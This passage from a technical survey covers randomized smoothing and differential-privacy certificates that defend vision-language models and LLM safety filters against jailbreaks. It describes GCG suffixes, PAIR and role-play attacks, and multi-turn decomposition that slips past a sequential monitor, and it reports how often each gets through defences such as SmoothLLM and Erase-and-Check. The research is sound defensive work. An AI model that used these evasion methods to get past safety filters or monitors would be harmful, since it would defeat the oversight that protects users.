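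*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest limit. Even if the noise can vary freely from one input to the next, a certificate based only on label probabilities cannot give useful accuracy beyond a per-pixel change of the order of 1/√d. The difficulty arises because a fixed per-pixel limit allows attacks of greater straight-line length as the picture grows. None of these results shows that smoothing fails against attacks whose straight-line length is fixed.

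### Ways around the limit

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that larger pictures also tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. If the tolerable σ grew with √d, the extra noise would cancel the attacker's gain. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures at three resolutions and found that higher-resolution versions of the same pictures had larger certified per-pixel radii, which supported the argument. But it mostly failed when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, whose pictures have 49 times as many values. People use high resolution for tasks that need fine detail, which noise destroys first.

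A second reply is that the certificates understate robustness. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a standard certificate must hold for every network with the observed vote shares, including absurd ones such as the brightness-adding classifier. They show that for some sharply curved decision boundaries, the certified value can fall to zero in high dimensions even though the smoothed classifier is almost never wrong. They also found signs of this in real networks, where a better certificate was possible for nearly half of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

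One proposed remedy is to probe the network with several kinds of noise when computing the certificate, but use only one kind to make decisions. This can get as close as desired to the best possible certificate. Without prior knowledge of the network, however, the number of noise distributions needed grows exponentially with the input's dimension, which makes the method infeasible for an image with 150,528 values.

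Practical gains have been more modest. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) chooses the noise level separately for each input and reports advantages of roughly 9% to 17% on ImageNet at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. These radii are still much smaller than the faint change to every pixel, which has length 12.2.

### Smoothing a vision-language model

For jailbreaks, the damage from noise depends on where the harmful request is. In one common attack, the request is plain text and the attacker alters an accompanying picture until the model complies. The picture can be unrelated to the request, in which case adding heavy noise to it doesn't make the model less able to refuse. But that much noise would ruin the service for users who ask about their own photographs.

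Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certify refusals in this setting. A vision-language model returns sentences rather than labels, and two refusals rarely use the same words, so a simple vote over answers would not work. They use a second model to classify each answer as harmful or harmless, then take the majority classification. They add noise only to the image, and the proof covers only changes to the image.

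The paper has a theorem to account for the judge's mistakes. Let e be the judge's error rate and q the share of answers it calls harmless. The true harmless share is then (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which is at least q whenever q is above one half and e is below it. A defender could therefore use q as a lower bound without knowing e. But this assumes the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmless and harmful answers. If it never flags a harmless answer but misses 30% of harmful ones, and 60% of answers are harmful, it calls 58% harmless. The system then certifies a harmless majority even though most answers are harmful. The proof always guarantees only that the judge's majority verdict stays the same.

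The experiments used the open model LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5, and a small Google model, Gemma 2, as the judge. The average radius with 10,000 noisy copies was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. Some requests got no certificate because the model complied on most noisy copies even before any attack. Seferis and colleagues, who were mainly interested in the number of copies, estimate that n copies give about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the ideal radius, where z is 3.29 at their confidence level. In practice, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000. Because the copies can run in parallel, 100 took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a single answer.

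These drawbacks are small enough for some real uses, but the certified distances are still short. Even if the model refuses all 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of only 1.6. On a 224 by 224 picture, that is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about one brightness step.

### Text and image together

An attacker who can alter the picture can usually alter the text as well. Suppose a safety filter flags a harmful request on 90% of noisy copies. A text certificate shows that no short suffix can push this below 60%, and an image certificate with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. Either attack fails alone, but an attacker who adds the suffix first may lower the flag rate to 60%, which cuts the certified image radius to 0.13. The defender cannot promise both guarantees at once because both certificates rely on the same margin.

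Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, work out the exact worst case for an attacker who does both. Their defence randomly replaces tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image. For each possible noisy text z, let p(z) be its probability given the original prompt, p′(z) its probability given the attacker's prompt, and γ(z) = p′(z)/p(z). As in the Neyman–Pearson argument for images, the worst possible filter flags the combinations of text and image that the attack makes relatively least likely, up to some threshold t. For an image change of length r, the defender finds the t that solves

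Σ p(z) · Φ(a(z)) = P, where a(z) = r/2σ + (σ/r) · ln(t/γ(z)),

and P is the share of noisy copies that the filter flags before the attack. After the attack, the filter still flags at least

Σ p′(z) · Φ(a(z) − r/σ).

Both sums run over all noisy texts. If the text stays the same, every γ(z) is 1 and the result is the usual Gaussian formula. The Gaussian noise on the image also makes the calculation easier, because it spreads probability continuously, so a single threshold is enough. With text alone, each noisy text has its own fixed amount of probability, and the worst case may have to split one of these amounts. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) solves that version as a knapsack problem, in which a packer fills a limited space with the most valuable items.

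Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe. They used 400 memes whose caption and picture each pass the filter alone but are hateful in combination. Here, burying the picture would also bury the harm. On 100 examples where at least one method gave a certificate, the averages for added suffixes were:

| Method | Image radius | Added tokens |
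|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both, with the joint certificate | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

Joint protection thus sacrifices little on either side, but it covers only tiny changes to the text. The joint method could certify almost nothing when the attacker added five tokens. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, it covered 0.33 tokens on average, often because changing one or two words actually makes a hateful meme harmless.

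The image radii are larger than those for LLaVA 1.6, mostly because of the decision rule. The filter blocks an input if its estimated probability of being unsafe exceeds 0.0046%, rather than 50%. At σ = 1, this alone adds 3.91 to every image radius. When the researchers attacked 20 examples within the certified limits, about 74% of noisy copies were classified as safe, so a 50% threshold would have let the typical attack through. With the lower threshold, however, roughly one false alarm in 20,000 noisy copies is enough to block a harmless meme. The main experiments used only unsafe pairs, so they do not measure how often that happens.

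The noise reduces accuracy even on unsafe pairs. With a quarter of tokens replaced and σ = 0.5, accuracy was 94% when noise was added only to the suffix, but 34% when it was added to the whole text. A deployed filter receives a single string, so it would have to locate the start of the suffix before adding noise only there. Certification took about 500 seconds per input on one graphics processor.

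Gaussian noise at least preserved the link between caption and picture. Delattre and colleagues compared it with a method that shows the filter random subsets of the tokens and image patches. Keeping half of each cut the average share of unsafe verdicts from 100% to 12%, because the word and the part of the picture that revealed the harm rarely survived together. They count this as a complete failure to certify, but they must have used a stricter threshold here, since 12% is far above 0.0046%.

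### Counting tokens and measuring them

Certificates for text usually count changed tokens, so replacing "big" with "large" counts as much as replacing it with a string of code. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) proposes measuring both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move. The method combines random selection of a subset of tokens with Gaussian noise on embeddings. It handles suffixes by padding the prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens, so an added token counts as a replacement and does not shift the others.

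Dropping tokens at random and adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings complement each other. If each copy contained a random half of the tokens, for example, three changed tokens would all be missing from one copy in eight. In the other copies, the noise would hide part of the change, and it would hide more if the new embeddings were closer to the old ones. Measuring a change by embedding distance, rather than by the number of changed tokens, therefore helps most against attacks that substitute similar words. The gain should be small against gibberish strings found by search if the attacker picks tokens whose embeddings are far from the originals.

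### Attackers who ignore the distance

Critics of certificates object that real attackers have no reason to stay within a set distance of the original input. Cullen and colleagues note that slightly rotating or shifting a picture can move it a long way in straight-line distance while hardly changing how it looks. An attacker can also choose a measure that the certificate handles badly, as with the faint change to every pixel. Cullen and colleagues add that current radii are often too small to rule out even invisible changes. They worry more about "security theater", in which an organisation drops its other safeguards because it has been promised a "guarantee". Fluent jailbreaks escape any limit on changed tokens, but Pratap and colleagues observe that they do not refute a theorem about suffixes, which never applied to them.

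Defenders of certificates largely accept these limits. Seferis and colleagues say that distance measures cannot capture every way of altering an input, and Delattre and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a complete safety guarantee. They argue from the poor record of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues used full access to the models' internals to attack defences without randomness, and found that most had almost no robustness left. A proof at least rules out one family of attacks permanently, including those that nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues concede that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but doubt that it outweighs the complacency it may cause.

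How useful a certificate is depends on who controls the input. If a user writes the whole prompt, a certificate blocks only one method of attack, the small machine-optimised change. An attacker who hides instructions in someone else's photograph has to keep the picture looking normal, and a distance limit describes that constraint fairly well. This is the most favourable case for image certificates, but even here a hard-to-see change of eight brightness steps per pixel is about eight times larger than the best radius that σ = 0.5 can certify with 10,000 copies.

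## Random edits to text prompts

Token numbers are only labels, so defenders cannot add Gaussian noise to them as they can to pixel values. Instead, they randomly edit the text, keeping some characters or words and hiding or replacing others. The theory still applies because differential privacy compares the probabilities of outputs and doesn't require the inputs or outputs to be numbers.

### Masks, replacements and synonyms

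Masking, which replaces tokens with a blank marker, is the simplest edit to analyse. Suppose the defender masks each token with probability β = 0.25. If two prompts differ in one token, their noisy copies can match only when that token is masked, which happens a quarter of the time. In privacy terms, ε is 0 and δ is 0.75. Changing one token could therefore lower a 99% refusal rate by at most 75 percentage points, to 24%.

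Random replacement swaps a token for one chosen uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. Any token can become any other, so δ can be 0, but ε is then very large. With a replacement probability of β = 0.25 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the original token survives 75% of the time, while each possible replacement appears about 0.0005% of the time. The first probability is about 151,000 times the second, so ε is 11.9, which on its own gives almost no guarantee.

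Both edits ignore meaning, so "big" is as likely to become "seven" as "large". Privacy researchers have also tried adding noise to a word's embedding and returning the nearest real word, a method that *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023) describes. Choosing the nearest word does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because of the post-processing rule. But embeddings are unevenly spaced, and *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) points out that strong noise tends to move a word in a crowded region past its close neighbours to a dissimilar word.

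The exponential mechanism, another standard tool of differential privacy, chooses directly among the candidate words. The defender gives each candidate r a score u(x, r) for how well it would replace the original word x, and then picks r with probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(x, r) / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that any candidate's score can change when x changes. This satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. Changing x alters each candidate's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). It also alters the sum of all the weights, by which the defender divides, by at most e^(ε/2). Together they change any probability by at most e^ε.

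For example, suppose the candidates to replace "big" are "big", "large" and "huge", with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. With ε = 2 and Δ = 1, the mechanism picks them 41%, 34% and 25% of the time. If the original word were "huge", with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 1, the probabilities would be 27%, 29% and 44%. A reader who sees "huge" in the output therefore learns little about the original word. *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018) uses the same mechanism for whole strings of symbols, with a score that falls quickly as more symbols differ from the original.

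*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applies the exponential mechanism to text classifiers. Its method, WordDP, protects against an attacker who replaces words with synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes this as treating a sentence as a database and each word as a record, much as PixelDP treats an image and its pixels. Sampling from the exact mechanism is slow, so Wang and colleagues run a simulated version that keeps the guarantee. They report that WordDP is more accurate than the leading certified method of the time and more than 30 times as efficient.

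WordDP does not transfer directly to jailbreaks, though, because a gibberish suffix adds tokens rather than replacing words with synonyms. Chatbot users also write far more varied text than the reviews and news items researchers usually test classifiers on. Defences against suffixes have mostly used cruder edits.

### SmoothLLM step by step

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) built the defence in *SmoothLLM* on the fragility of machine-made suffixes. They worked mainly with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a widely used program that searches for such suffixes. With one finished suffix per request, GCG jailbroke the open model Vicuna on 98% of requests and Llama 2 on about half.

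The defence randomly edits several copies of the prompt and has the model answer each one. An edit can insert a random character, swap one character for another, or overwrite a continuous stretch of text. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender does not know whether it contains a suffix or where. A judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system gives the user a random answer from the majority.

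With character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies, with a tenth of the characters swapped, reduced it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2, because the attack then succeeds only if the model complies with both copies.

The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also found that with four or fewer copies, more noise sometimes appeared to make attacks more successful. The model often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words, and some judge programs counted that reply as a jailbreak.

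### The assumption behind the formula

SmoothLLM's published guarantee assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. The chance α that one edited copy stops the attack is therefore the chance that the edits change at least k characters in the suffix.

Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let the defender swap M of them. The chance that exactly i swaps fall in the suffix is the chance of drawing i red balls when taking M balls from an urn of m, m_S of them red. This gives

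α = Σ [C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] · B(i), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

A random replacement can match the original character, so the factor B(i) is the chance that at least k of those i swaps make a change. (The 2023 paper prints C(M, i) as the first factor, apparently by mistake.) The binomial formula then converts α into the chance that the vote blocks the attack.

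For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, a defender who swaps a tenth of the characters makes 24 swaps, about ten of them in the suffix. The guarantee then depends heavily on k. These figures assume an alphabet of 100 characters:

| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | One copy stops the attack (α) | A ten-copy vote holds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 57% | 77% |
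| 15 | 2% | Under 0.001% |

An attacker who finds a suffix that survives 14 changes instead of 5 therefore goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The defender can respond by editing more characters, but this also makes harmless prompts harder to read.

### A failure rate instead of a sharp limit

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* tests k-instability using 500 harmful requests, attacks by GCG and PAIR, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The gradual fall in success rates turned out to be roughly exponential. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, the fitted curve is

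success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The revised certificate therefore assumes only that a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. This ε, written ε_f below, is a failure rate for the defence and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The lower bound on α becomes (1 − ε_f) times the probability that at least k edits land in the suffix. Setting ε_f to 0 gives the original guarantee.

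If an organisation accepts ε_f = 0.05, it can set k = 6, where the curve first falls below 5%. In the 240-character prompt, at least six of the 24 edits land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 97.8%, or about 93%. The paper suggests ten copies for an organisation that wants the defence to hold 95% of the time. By the same formula, two copies already give 99.5%, and ten give 99.998%.

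These figures are less reliable than they look, because the binomial formula requires the failure rate for the particular suffix in use, while the curve shows an average over many suffixes. If one suffix in twenty survived every edit and the others survived none, the average failure rate would be 5%, but that one suffix would defeat the vote every time, however many copies the defender made, and an attacker who can test suffixes would look for it.

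The fitted curve also levels off at 1.3%, so no choice of k supports an ε_f of 1%. The curve fitted for patches instead of swaps levels off at 4.3%. The paper acknowledges that its curves may not hold for other attacks or larger models, and it assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. The revised assumption about attacks is more realistic, but the guarantee still depends on how known attacks behave.

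### Erasing the suffix

A defender can assume where the suffix is instead of assuming that it is fragile. Erase-and-Check, one of the defences that Pratap and colleagues audited, deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. A safety filter checks the original and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

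If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens, leaving the plain request. The system therefore catches attacked requests at least as often as the filter catches plain ones. This guarantee covers every suffix of up to d tokens and does not depend on random noise. Pratap and colleagues cite certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for the system's two original filters. However, a harmless prompt must pass d + 1 checks instead of one, and the simple version does not protect against tokens inserted in the middle.

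### The worst case as a knapsack

The only assumption Chen and colleagues make about an attack is how many tokens it changes. They protect a detector, a language model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless before another model answers them. Their defence, DiffTextPure, randomly masks or replaces tokens, uses a separate model to repair the text, and passes the result to the detector. The proof still holds after the repair step because it covers anything computed from the noisy text.

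The defender knows how often the detector flags noisy copies of a harmful request, and wants to know how far that rate could fall after an attacker changes d tokens. This resembles a knapsack problem in which each possible noisy text is an item. Each text the detector flags accounts for part of the known flag rate on the original request and adds something to the flag rate on the attacked request. The worst possible detector matches the known rate on the original while flagging noisy copies of the attacked request as rarely as possible.

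Take a harmful request followed by one final word, and a vocabulary of just three words: "please", "now" and "zx". The original prompt ends in "please", and the attacker changes this to "zx". The noise keeps the final word half the time and swaps in each of the other two a quarter of the time. There are then three possible noisy texts:

| Noisy text ends in | Probability from the original | Probability from the attacked prompt | Ratio |
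|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "now" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "zx" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |

Suppose the detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1 and averages at least 0.60 on noisy copies of the original prompt. The worst detector takes the texts in order of ratio, lowest first:

- Giving "please" a score of 1 accounts for 0.50 of the 0.60 and adds 0.25 to the average on the attacked prompt.
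- The remaining 0.10 comes from "now". A score of 0.4 is enough, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and it adds another 0.10 on the attacked prompt.
- "zx" gets a score of 0.

The average on the attacked prompt is 0.35, and no detector that meets the condition can have a lower average. A system that blocks prompts with an average of at least 0.3 would therefore still block this one. The certified radius for images comes from the same Neyman–Pearson argument.

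If the detector can only answer yes or no, it cannot give "now" a score of 0.4. Flagging "please" alone reaches only 0.50, so the detector must also flag a second text. Choosing "now" adds the least to the average on the attacked prompt, bringing it to 0.50. Restricting the detector to yes-or-no answers therefore raises the guarantee from 0.35 to 0.50.

A real vocabulary allows far too many noisy texts to list, but many have the same ratio. Only the d positions that the attacker changed matter, because the probabilities at the others cancel. For random replacement, Chen and colleagues group the texts by i, the number of those positions where the noisy text differs from the original, and j, the number where it differs from the attacked prompt. With V tokens in the vocabulary and α′ = β/(V − 1) as the chance of each particular replacement, a group has total probability

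C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V − 2)^(i + j − d) · α′^i · (1 − β)^(d − i)

under the original prompt, and every text in it has the ratio (α′/(1 − β))^(j − i). The solver then packs a few groups instead of an astronomical number of texts.

Masking needs only two groups. With probability β^d, the markers cover all d changed positions and the attack makes no difference. In every other case, the worst detector loses everything. A flag rate of p can therefore fall to p − (1 − β^d) but no lower, which is exactly the differential privacy bound with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − β^d. If the system blocks prompts whose flag rate is at least τ, the proof covers d changed tokens whenever

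β^d ≥ 1 − p + τ.

For the same p, β and τ, random replacement gives a radius at least as large as masking does, except when the noise level is extremely high. The difference is slight for a large vocabulary.

### How many changed tokens the proofs cover

Chen and colleagues tested their certificates on 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, with a million noisy copies of each. When the noise altered a tenth of the tokens, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o with random replacement. The average for Vicuna was about 1.

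These small numbers are partly unavoidable, since the harm in a short request may depend on just two or three words, such as an action and its target. If masking K tokens removes the harm, the noise removes it from a fraction β^K of copies. A detector that only flags harmful text will miss those copies, so p is at most 1 − β^K, and the condition above fails once d reaches K. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that K − 1 averages 2.12 for these requests, so 2.02 is close to the maximum for any such certificate.

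For suffix attacks, they left the first ten tokens unchanged, added padding at the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With a quarter of the tokens altered, a detector based on Llama 3 had an average radius of 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 6.57 for masking. Masking had the larger radius despite the theorem, which compares the two at the same flag rate p. These figures count substitutions within the padded region, so they do not certify protection against any suffix of six tokens. The proof does not cover insertions or deletions.

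The same method also gives SmoothLLM a guarantee that doesn't assume k-instability. The guarantee covers an average of 5.26 changed characters, far fewer than the roughly 100 characters in a typical GCG suffix.

All of these results depend on blocking a prompt at an extremely low flag rate, 0.0046% or more, the same threshold as in the test of LLaVA-Guard. At the edge of the certified radius, the detector might flag only one noisy copy in 22,000, so a defender who ran ten copies would almost always miss the attack. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10% in six test configurations, the average radius fell to zero.

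The masking formula shows why a majority vote cannot do much better. Certifying a 20-token change with a 50% threshold requires β^20 to be at least 0.5, so the defender would have to mask about 97% of the tokens. Even with the very low threshold, masking a quarter of the tokens can certify at most seven changes, no matter how good the detector is.

### Attacks with full access to the defence

A certificate gives a lower limit on robustness, and an attack gives an upper limit. Chen and colleagues measured the upper limit for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each of the 50 requests, they ran a search of up to 500 steps for a 20-token suffix, using the complete defended system.

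| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None, or one of four defences without randomness | 98–100% |
| SmoothLLM | 32–38% |
| Random token replacement | 14–18% |
| Random masking | 12–20% |

Noise clearly made the search harder. Robey and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary ones, so success on a third of requests already shows that this early test understated the risk. Chen and colleagues think their own figures are still too favourable to the randomised defences. Random edits make it hard for a search program to tell whether one suffix is better than another, and a failed search does not prove that no good suffix exists. Twenty tokens are also enough to make a detector classify a harmful request as harmless.

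The proofs cover about six changed tokens at a threshold that few real systems could use. A strong search with 20 tokens fails most of the time, but much stronger attacks may exist. The success rates also rely on a simple judge that checks answers for a fixed list of refusal phrases, not for harmful content.

### An audit with ordinary jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested jailbreaks that do not use a suffix. They collected 100 semantic jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with six defences, and obtained 13,800 records.

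Besides SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, three of the defences work on single prompts. Self-Denoised Smoothing masks 30% of the tokens, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies. Semantic Smoothing also takes a vote over seven copies, but paraphrases, summarises or translates the prompt instead of adding character noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that this gave the best balance of safety and answer quality on three models and three attacks. A perplexity filter blocks text that another language model finds very improbable, as it does most GCG suffixes. The success rates, in per cent, were:

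| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Semantic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

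Without a defence, each model answered each prompt once, so these rates do not account for repeated attempts. SmoothLLM raised the mean from 13.33% to 15.17%, or 11 more successes in 600 conversations, a difference well within chance. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence, since four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence.

The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, reads the whole conversation after each turn and can stop it. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-turn conversations that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. The attack succeeded in 42.1% of them, and the monitor missed 88% of the successes. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all the single-turn prompts, but the attack succeeded against it 75.7% of the time. The monitor adds no noise, but the result shows that a model's responses to single prompts are a poor guide to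 its behaviour in longer conversations.

### Why meaning defeats the premises

A role-play has no suffix for SmoothLLM to break. The harmful content is spread across the whole prompt, and a model can still follow the story when a tenth of the prompt's characters are swapped. In the formula, the k needed to break the attack exceeds M, the number of edits, so α is zero. The vote then matches the model's response to a slightly misspelt version of the request.

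Erase-and-Check has a similar problem, because deleting the end of a role-play leaves a shorter role-play instead of a plain harmful request. Pratap and colleagues erased 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, and the success rate was 13.16% each time. For every prompt, either all the shortened versions counted as safe or none did, so erasing none of these amounts exposed a hidden request.

The knapsack certificate does not depend on suffixes or fragility, but it only covers prompts within two or six tokens of the plain request, and a role-play is far outside that radius. Paraphrasing fails here because a faithful paraphrase preserves the prompt's meaning, which is what carries the attack.

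Noise might help the attacker. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, and Pratap and colleagues suggest this is because misspelt text no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse. If so, more noise should widen the gap on borderline models, but they did not test this. Chen and colleagues' results offer some support. They tested an attack that uses a series of examples in the prompt instead of an optimised suffix. Random token replacement raised its success rate on Vicuna from 34% to 84%, and masking raised it to 70%.

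The rise on Phi-4 is weaker evidence on its own. Its p-value is about 0.03, but it was the largest rise among 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. One or two results that strong would be likely by chance. Some of the other changes also look like random variation. Erase-and-Check, in its published form, can only block prompts, so it should not be able to raise DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 0 to 11%. The perplexity filter cannot have caused Gemma 4's rise from 0 to 5% either. The models' answers or the judge's verdicts probably varied between runs.

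Only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 had failures for a defence to prevent, so the averages mostly describe those two models. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers, and people checked only a subset. Pratap and colleagues also used public prompts without adapting them to any defence. The failures are stronger evidence of weakness because the attacker needed no special skill, but the low rates on the other four models do not show how they would fare against someone who keeps trying.

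## Combining guarantees within one answer

The defences described so far add noise to each copy of an input once, and everything after that is post-processing. Other defences use the original input several times before reaching a decision, and a language model uses its prompt again for every token it writes. Each use gives an attacker's small change another chance to affect the result. Composition rules combine the guarantees for the individual steps into a total guarantee. They apply within one answer because every step uses the same protected input, which is not generally true of an attacker's successive attempts.

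### Four ways to add up

The simplest rule is to add the ε values of the steps. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves this from the fact that the probability of a series of independent outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio of the series' probabilities under two neighbouring inputs is therefore a product of ratios, each at most e^ε. A hundred steps, each with ε = 0.1, have a total ε of 10.

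No smaller total is valid for every possible output, but the outputs that reach it are extremely rare. With Laplace noise, the ratio is at its maximum only if the noise is positive in every step, which for 100 steps has a probability of 1 in 2^100. In a typical run, some outputs favour one input and some favour the other, so they partly cancel. Steinke shows that the logarithm of the ratio for one step has a mean of at most ε²/2 and a variance of at most ε². Over k independent steps, the mean is at most kε²/2 and the standard deviation at most ε√k. Allowing a small failure probability δ then gives the rule known as advanced composition:

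ε_total = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For small ε the second term dominates, so the total grows roughly with √k instead of k. With 100 steps at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is 0.50 + 5.26 = 5.76. Simple addition still gives a smaller total for 30 or fewer such steps. It also does so for any number of steps when ε is 2 or more, because the first term alone is then at least kε.

Gaussian noise has a neater rule. Dong, Roth and Su prove in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) that the μ values add in squares:

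μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

The outputs of k Gaussian steps form a single Gaussian in k dimensions. Changing the input shifts the Gaussian's centre by μ₁ along one axis, μ₂ along the next and so on. The total μ is the straight-line length of that shift, √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²), so a hundred steps with μ = 0.1 have a total μ of 1.

The fourth rule uses the Rényi divergence, which Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed as a measure of privacy. For output distributions P and Q, the divergence of order α is

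D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1).

Rényi divergence of order α averages a power of the probability ratio instead of taking the largest ratio, and a higher α gives more weight to outputs with large ratios. Divergences of the same order add. To convert the total back to ε, the defender adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) to it and chooses the α that gives the smallest result.

| Rule | Each of 100 steps | Total | Total as ε, with δ = 10⁻⁶ |
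|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | ε = 0.1 | ε = 10 | 10 (also valid with δ = 0) |
| Advanced | ε = 0.1 | ε = 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Rényi | Divergence of 0.005α | Divergence of 0.5α | 5.76 |
| Gaussian | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 | 4.89 |

The advanced and Rényi totals agree because Steinke's proof of advanced composition also uses Rényi divergences. The Gaussian total is lower because it uses the exact shape of the noise, while the other rules cover any noise that meets the stated limit.

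All four rules allow each step to depend on the outputs of earlier steps, provided that the step's own guarantee holds whatever those outputs were. A defence can therefore use those outputs to select what to examine next.

### Several looks at one image

Lyu and colleagues build their defence, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, on this property. It takes k noisy looks at an image. If look i adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_i, an alteration of length r gives it μ_i = r/σ_i. The squares add up to a total of

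μ = r · √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²).

The k looks therefore give the same guarantee as one look with

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²),

and Cohen and colleagues' formula turns this σ into the certified radius. In the earlier example, a single look with σ = 0.5 and a 90% refusal rate gave a radius of 0.64. Two looks with a standard deviation of 0.71 each give the same radius at the same refusal rate.

If the defender takes two independent looks at the same unaltered image and averages them, the variance of the noise halves. Its standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.5, the same as a single look would have given. The composition theorem gives the same total when the second look depends on the first, so the defender can choose what to examine next without reducing the certified radius.

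This works only if the defence adapts to noisy results and never to the raw input. Lyu and colleagues criticise earlier methods that choose a noise level for each image and then compute the certificate as if that level had been fixed. An attacker's altered image might get a different noise level, which the certificate doesn't account for.

### Masking the irrelevant pixels

Lyu and colleagues use two looks at the image to defend against attacks that change every pixel slightly. If an attacker changes each of d pixel values by up to c, the length of the total change can reach c√d. A background pixel can add as much to this length as a pixel that matters, so removing the background would reduce the noise that the defence needs.

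The defence first adds noise to the whole image and passes the result to a network that produces a mask, which gives each pixel value a weight between 0 and 1. The defence then multiplies the original image by this mask and adds fresh noise. Masking limits the length of the attacker's change to c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The fresh noise can therefore be scaled down from a level proportional to √d to one proportional to ‖w‖ without changing μ. Finally, the defence combines the two noisy images, favouring the clearer one at each pixel, and classifies the result.

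Suppose the relevant object fills a ninth of the picture and the mask removes everything else. The noise in the second look then falls by two thirds, from 0.71 to 0.24. Combining the two looks reduces the noise on the object to 0.22, compared with 0.5 for ordinary smoothing. With less noise, more of the classifier's votes agree and the certified radius grows.

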